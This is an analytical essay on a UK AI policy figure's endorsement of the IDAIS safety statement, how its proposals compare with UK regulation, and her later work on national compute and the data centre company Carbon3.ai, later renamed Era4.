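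This does not show that she changed her mind. Seven of the 19 Oxford signatories signed neither the Beijing nor the Venice statement. One of them was Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who has campaigned on existential risk for years.

The signatories first warned of misuse, because people could easily get around the safety filters on advanced models, and such models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control. Even systems that did what their designers wanted, they warned, could weaken existing institutions. Taking these dangers together, they believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is stronger, with "will" in place of "may", but Khareghani presumably relied on the English.

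Most of their proposals went well beyond British policy, both then and when she defended the UK's approach in June 2024:

| The signatories' proposal | UK policy in June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies | No register of models |
| Compulsory independent audits of security and model safety | Voluntary testing by the AI Safety Institute |
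| A duty to share risk assessments with the authorities | Encouragement to publish safety policies |
| Government tracking of AI incidents | No compulsory reporting of incidents |
| Red lines, with immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one | No general power to shut down a model |
| A third of leading developers' AI research and development spending on safety | No spending target |

Registration comes first because a government cannot inspect a model it does not know about. The signatories wanted registration to cover the creation, sale and use of powerful models, but they did not say how powerful a model must be to require it. Too low a threshold would catch ordinary university research, while too high a threshold could miss a smaller model that was still dangerous.

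The red lines would reverse the usual burden of proof by requiring developers to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system would not cross them. Developers would have to do this before release and, for the most advanced models, also during training. This is close to licensing, and in the Chinese version developers would need the regulator's approval. The signatories did not define the lines, so Khareghani endorsed the principle before the dialogues had settled what it would forbid. The Beijing group set out some red lines in March 2024, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves autonomously.

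Shutdown would be the hardest proposal to carry out. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but once it has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot reliably find every copy.

The spending target was an appeal to companies, not a proposed law. To meet it, a developer with an annual AI research and development budget of £900m would spend a third, £300m, on safety. Companies could appear to meet the target by relabelling existing work as safety research, so somebody would have to define the term and check the accounts.

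### Does the statement conflict with the UK approach?

The UK's context-specific approach and the IDAIS proposals mostly cover different things. If a recruitment company built its software on a large general-purpose model, the existing data and equality regulators would deal with the hiring product under the UK approach. Under the IDAIS proposals, the model's developer would have registered the model and submitted it to auditors before the recruitment company used it. A model could pass every audit for catastrophic risk and still rank women below men, and a fair hiring product could run on a model that also helps somebody make a weapon.

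Khareghani wanted British rules to be proportionate and based on risk, a principle that can cover both responsible AI and extreme risk. A court can award compensation after a hiring system treats someone unfairly, but compensation could not put things right after people lost control of a powerful AI system. A proportionate approach can therefore justify light rules for most software and strict advance checks for a few models.

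The conflict is over whether regulation by sector is enough. Ministers told Parliament in November 2023 that they had encouraged leading AI companies to publish their safety policies and had launched the AI Safety Institute. A month later Computer Weekly reported the view of Lizzie Greenhalgh, head of AI regulation at the technology department, that the year's advances in generative AI had "proved the value and the strength" of the context-based approach. The IDAIS signatories had seen the same advances and concluded that governments needed compulsory rules for the models themselves, including registration of advanced models. That position is inconsistent with the view that existing regulators are sufficient.

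Khareghani's 2024 position, "somewhere in the middle", is compatible with everything she had signed, and she did not claim that existing regulators were sufficient. It is still odd that she proposed no rules for the models themselves, since she had endorsed a list of them in October 2023. The most likely explanation is that she was writing a history of the government's approach rather than a programme of her own. She may also have cared less about the proposals than the main organisers did. The gaps that MPs on the business committee identified in November 2026 included incident reporting and halting deployment, and she had endorsed similar measures on both three years earlier.

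### Her signature and her own words

A signature on a joint statement is weaker evidence of a person's views than an article they wrote. People sign such statements because they agree with the main message, and may have doubts about particular sentences. Khareghani was willing to have her name and her employers' names appear beside a warning about existential risk, but this does not establish that she wrote any of the statement, thinks such a catastrophe is likely, or ranks it above bias and inequality.

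Khareghani does not appear to have discussed existential risk publicly in her own words. Neither "AI for Everybody" nor her comment on the Ambassadors Council mentions it. Responsible AI UK contributed to an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by Bengio, but the programme's chief executive, Sarvapali Ramchurn, was its senior adviser on the report, and his main subject was sustainability.

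Khareghani's activities in the week of the Bletchley summit suggest that she saw no need to choose between the two sets of concerns. Responsible AI UK had helped to found the AI Fringe, a series of events meant to widen the discussion beyond the summit's focus on the most advanced models. On 30 October, the day before the IDAIS statement came out, Khareghani spoke there on a panel about Responsible AI UK's consultations around the country. Neff (2023), in *AI Safety Summit Diary*, noted the risk that conversations about responsible AI would ignore the concerns of regional economies, but did not record what each speaker said.

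Some of her colleagues at King's were more suspicious of the summit's agenda. In *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (King's College London, 2023), Peta Masters argued that leading AI companies had an interest in exaggerating the dangers of their products so that governments would leave future decisions to them. This is a fair warning about letting companies write their own rules, but a weaker objection to the IDAIS proposals, which would put those companies under outside auditors and regulators. The proposals could still help large companies, because small competitors would find registration and audits harder to afford.

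## The case for UK compute and her move to industry

While she was still in government, Khareghani also worked on whether countries have enough compute to carry out their AI plans. The OECD compute taskforce listed in her Responsible AI UK biography had become the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate by the time it reported. The acknowledgements in the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) list her as one of the group's three former co-chairs. By then the co-chairs were a British official, an executive of the chip designer Nvidia and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. OECD staff led the drafting, so the report is better evidence of her work than of her views.

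The group found that no country had enough data on its AI compute, or a targeted plan for it. Many governments had published AI strategies without checking whether they had the machines to deliver them. The group suggested that they ask how much compute they have, how much they need and how they compare with other countries, and then apply three tests to a national plan:

- **Capacity**: does the country know its supply and demand, and has it forecast both?
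- **Effectiveness**: can people use the machines? This depends on skills, regulation, research and the cost of access.
- **Resilience**: is the supply secure against cyberattacks, shortages of parts and foreign control, and can the electricity grid support it sustainably?

A government that bought one enormous supercomputer might pass the first test but fail the other two if few researchers knew how to use it and all its spare parts came from one foreign supplier.

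### UK compute since 2023

The UK now has the kind of plan the OECD group found missing. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) committed up to £2bn to public compute by 2030. More than £1bn of this will expand the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and companies free computing time, from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS. One exaFLOP is a quintillion calculations per second. Up to £750m will pay for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

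Public machines will still be a small share of the total. DSIT forecast that the country would need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times all the data centre capacity it had in 2025. It expects private companies to build most of this. To help them, ministers are designating AI Growth Zones, where developers get support with planning and power.

DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), listed 38 of the government's 50 actions on AI as met. Ministers had designated five growth zones, which they credited with £28.2bn of investment, and had switched on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. According to DSIT, public AI compute had grown from 2 to 21 exaFLOPS in a year. That growth is the best evidence of progress because the machines are already working. Most of the £28.2bn had almost certainly only been promised, since ministers also wrote that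 they still had to bring the zones "from designation to delivery". The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (July 2025) judged that Britain was unlikely to reach 6 GW by 2030 at the pace of construction at the time.

### Khareghani joins Carbon3.ai

In November 2025 Carbon3.ai, a British company incorporated that June, announced Khareghani as its chief strategy officer. It planned to build data centres on old industrial and energy sites. In the announcement, she argued that to lead in AI the UK "must first secure the foundations that make it possible: compute, power, and data". She also described the company's work as "putting critical infrastructure back under UK control". The statement was issued in her name, though press officers often draft such statements.

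The company explained some of its numbers in UKTN's *Newly founded Carbon3.ai pledges £1bn to build ‘sovereign’ AI infrastructure*, and Peck, in *Carbon3.ai to invest £1bn in UK’s AI infrastructure network*, gave the size of the first site:

- **£1bn** was the estimated cost of the programme over several years. It was a budget, and the company did not say that it had raised the money.
- **50 MW** was the electricity generation the company had secured, which it planned to turn into data centre capacity. This is less than 1 per cent of the 6 GW in the government's forecast.
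- **£65m** was what the company had put into the programme so far, 6.5 per cent of the budget.
- **5 MW** was the size of the first site, due to open in the East Midlands in March 2026. It would use a tenth of the secured power.

The company had been more ambitious at its launch two months earlier, when it talked of more than 30 sites and 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, according to Computer Weekly's *Startup Carbon3.ai sets sights on building UK-wide sovereign ‘national grid for AI’*. It has since planned for up to 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt at another site. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would need about 250 MW, five times what the company had secured. Current chips use somewhat less power than the ones in that plan, but 100,000 of them would still need more than the company had secured.

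### Era4's sites

Carbon3.ai renamed itself Era4 in March 2026, the month its first site was due. There is no sign that the site opened on time. In June, the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics still described the company's Derbyshire project as planned, in an article that BeBeez republished as *Civo and Era4 launch Sovereign AI cloud offering in the UK* (2026).

According to Baxtel's trade directory entry *Era4*, a data centre beside the Erin landfill, near Chesterfield in Derbyshire, was running by October. This may be the delayed first site, since Derbyshire is in the East Midlands. But Carbon3.ai had separately listed Derbyshire as the location of its second site. If the Erin data centre is that second site, the first may not have opened.

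The company's largest plan is for Newport in South Wales. In October 2026 it released details of The Mill, a campus on a steelworks site that would eventually use 1 GW and hold up to 400,000 Nvidia GPUs. The first phase is due in 2027, according to Baxtel. For comparison, Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* gives the combined capacity of all Welsh data centres in 2024 as 154 MW.

Newport council has approved a much smaller project, the conversion of one disused building, with servers on the first floor, cars underneath, and eight jobs (Thomas, 2026, *Backing for new data centre on steelworks site*). The River Usk runs beside it, so the developer plans to keep sensitive equipment on raised platforms. The application did not state a computing capacity, according to Datacenter Dynamics in BeBeez's *Modular data center planned at steel factory in South Wales, UK* (2026). Era4 will therefore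 almost certainly need more permissions before it can build a 1 GW campus.

At the company's own estimate of £1bn for 50 MW, or £20m per megawatt, the full campus would cost about £20bn, although large sites may be cheaper per megawatt. Datacenter Dynamics found little public information on how Era4 is funded. Era4 appeared to be a subsidiary of Valencia Energy, which belongs to one of Britain's largest landfill operators and shares executives with Era4.

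Two smaller proposals had mixed results. Anglesey council turned one down in April 2026, and Canterbury approved another in October.

### What domestic ownership secures

Compute can be located in the UK without being British-owned. The OECD group thought compute could count as "sovereign" if it was subject to domestic law, and left governments to decide whether a foreign-owned data centre in their country was domestic. DSIT wants capacity that is physically in the UK and serves national goals, but it does not define sovereignty as self-sufficiency or insist on British owners. Carbon3.ai's chief executive, Tom Humphreys, went further than the government when he said it had called for 6 GW of "sovereign AI capacity", because the forecast covers AI-capable data centres whoever owns them.

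British ownership of a data centre has some advantages beyond a British location. An American cloud company with a data centre in Slough has to obey British law, but American authorities can also order it to hand over data it holds there. A British owner with no American parent is much less exposed to such orders. It can also decide which customers to serve in a shortage, and its profits are more likely to stay in the country.

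Era4's Chesterfield site still uses American technology, with Nvidia chips in systems from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Karl Havard, Era4's chief commercial officer, compared this to owning an American motorcycle that he bought, keeps in his garage and controls. *Era4 ties financial sovereignty to Britain’s AI infrastructure* (Gayton, 2026) takes the comparison from a video series linked to HPE and carries a disclosure.

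The comparison works for chips already installed, which would keep running if the United States stopped exporting them. It works less well over several years, because a data centre needs spare parts, software updates and eventually new chips. Gayton also pointed out that Era4 depends on software licences from HPE.

A British data centre does not give its users a right to foreign AI models. If an American developer withdrew a model that it had kept on its own servers, British machines could not run it. Models that anyone can download are safer in this respect, since a copy keeps working. In June 2026 Era4 and a company called Cosine agreed only to explore support for Lumen Sovereign, a language model developed in the UK.

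Ownership also doesn't determine who uses the machines. According to Baxtel, in November 2026 Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses, contracted the full capacity of the Chesterfield site for several years. Humphreys had said the aim was to give British companies, researchers and public bodies compute without relying on "foreign-controlled infrastructure". Some of Fireworks AI's customers may be British, but at this site they would have to get their compute through a foreign company.

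A large foreign tenant is also a commercial risk. In October 2026, DCD reported that Microsoft had pulled out of a delayed data centre in Essex, where it would have been the main customer of the developer, Nscale (*Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*).

The best case for domestic ownership is that it insures against losing access to foreign computing services. If hospitals come to rely on AI to read scans, and a trade dispute or a global shortage cuts off those services, the government cannot build a replacement in a week. Tim Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson on technology in the House of Lords, made a version of this argument when Civo, a British cloud company, announced a partnership with Era4. He said sovereign AI risked remaining "a slogan without substance" without domestic infrastructure.

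The best argument against British-owned compute is that the government could get much of the same protection more cheaply. It could require foreign-owned data centres in Britain to reserve capacity for public services in an emergency, and it could keep the encryption keys to sensitive data. The largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $300bn on compute in 2025, and a small British owner may struggle to match their prices or reliability. Even the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

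Khareghani's argument is therefore strongest for a limited amount of compute that handles sensitive data and essential services. It is a much weaker reason for British companies to own most of the 6 GW.

Her claim that compute, power and data must come "first" is also too strong. In the OECD group's own survey, 52 per cent of respondents had trouble getting enough AI compute, but only 13 per cent named availability as the main barrier. Cost came top at 44 per cent, followed by expertise at 20 per cent. These preliminary results predate the recent surge in demand, so availability probably matters more now. The UK Government's *Compute Evidence Annex* includes a projection that British demand could rise from 1.8 GW in 2024 to as much as 13.6 GW by 2035. But more data centres will not help a small company that cannot afford compute or has nobody who knows how to use it.

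### Landfill gas and the low-carbon claims

In her essay from around 2023, Khareghani wanted a model's environmental impact to be proportionate to the problem it solves. A data centre operator has little control over that, because its customers choose which models to run and what to use them for. It has more control over where its electricity comes from, which Era4 emphasises.

Its original idea was sensible. Rotting waste gives off methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and burning it for electricity turns it into carbon dioxide, which does much less damage. A data centre beside a landfill can use that electricity without waiting years for a large grid connection. The Canterbury site would get its electricity this way, through a private cable from the gas plant next door, according to Baxtel.

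The climate benefit is smaller if the plant was already selling its electricity to the grid, because other generators must then replace what the data centre takes, possibly by burning natural gas. A landfill also produces less gas as its waste ages. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how much of Era4's 50 MW is new generation.

Era4 has described its power more cautiously as its plans have grown. At its launch it promised to run entirely on renewable power from outside the grid, and in November 2025 it described its future sites as "fully sustainable". By June 2026 it called its power "lower-carbon" and planned to expand to more than 500 MW of "hybrid" power. The Chesterfield site uses the grid as backup. For Newport, the company has said only that electricity will come from various sources under long-term contracts, according to ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site summarising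 a Datacenter Dynamics report. The full campus would need 20 times the 50 MW the company says it generates now. The low-carbon claim is plausible for small landfill sites, but nobody outside the company can yet check it for Newport.

### Her commercial interest

Khareghani now speaks about compute as an executive of a company that would gain if the government and British businesses accepted her argument. Her London Tech Week biography from June 2026 lists that job and her continuing university and research programme roles in its first two paragraphs, so anyone who heard her speak there could find out whom she worked for.

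In April 2026 her Responsible AI UK biography still called her a "consultant and advisor in AI" and did not mention Carbon3.ai or Era4. The page was most likely out of date, since the company had publicly announced her appointment five months earlier. It is still worth updating, because Responsible AI UK spends public money and she leads its work with policymakers. Neither Khareghani, King's nor the programme appears to have commented publicly on how she separates the roles, and no one appears to have published a complaint that she has failed to.

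She worked on national compute for the OECD years before she had a commercial reason to, so the job does not explain her interest in the subject. Her emphasis on British control is newer. It does not appear in her earlier essay or her 2024 article on regulation, and it is also Era4's main selling point against larger foreign competitors. That part of her argument in particular therefore needs independent support.
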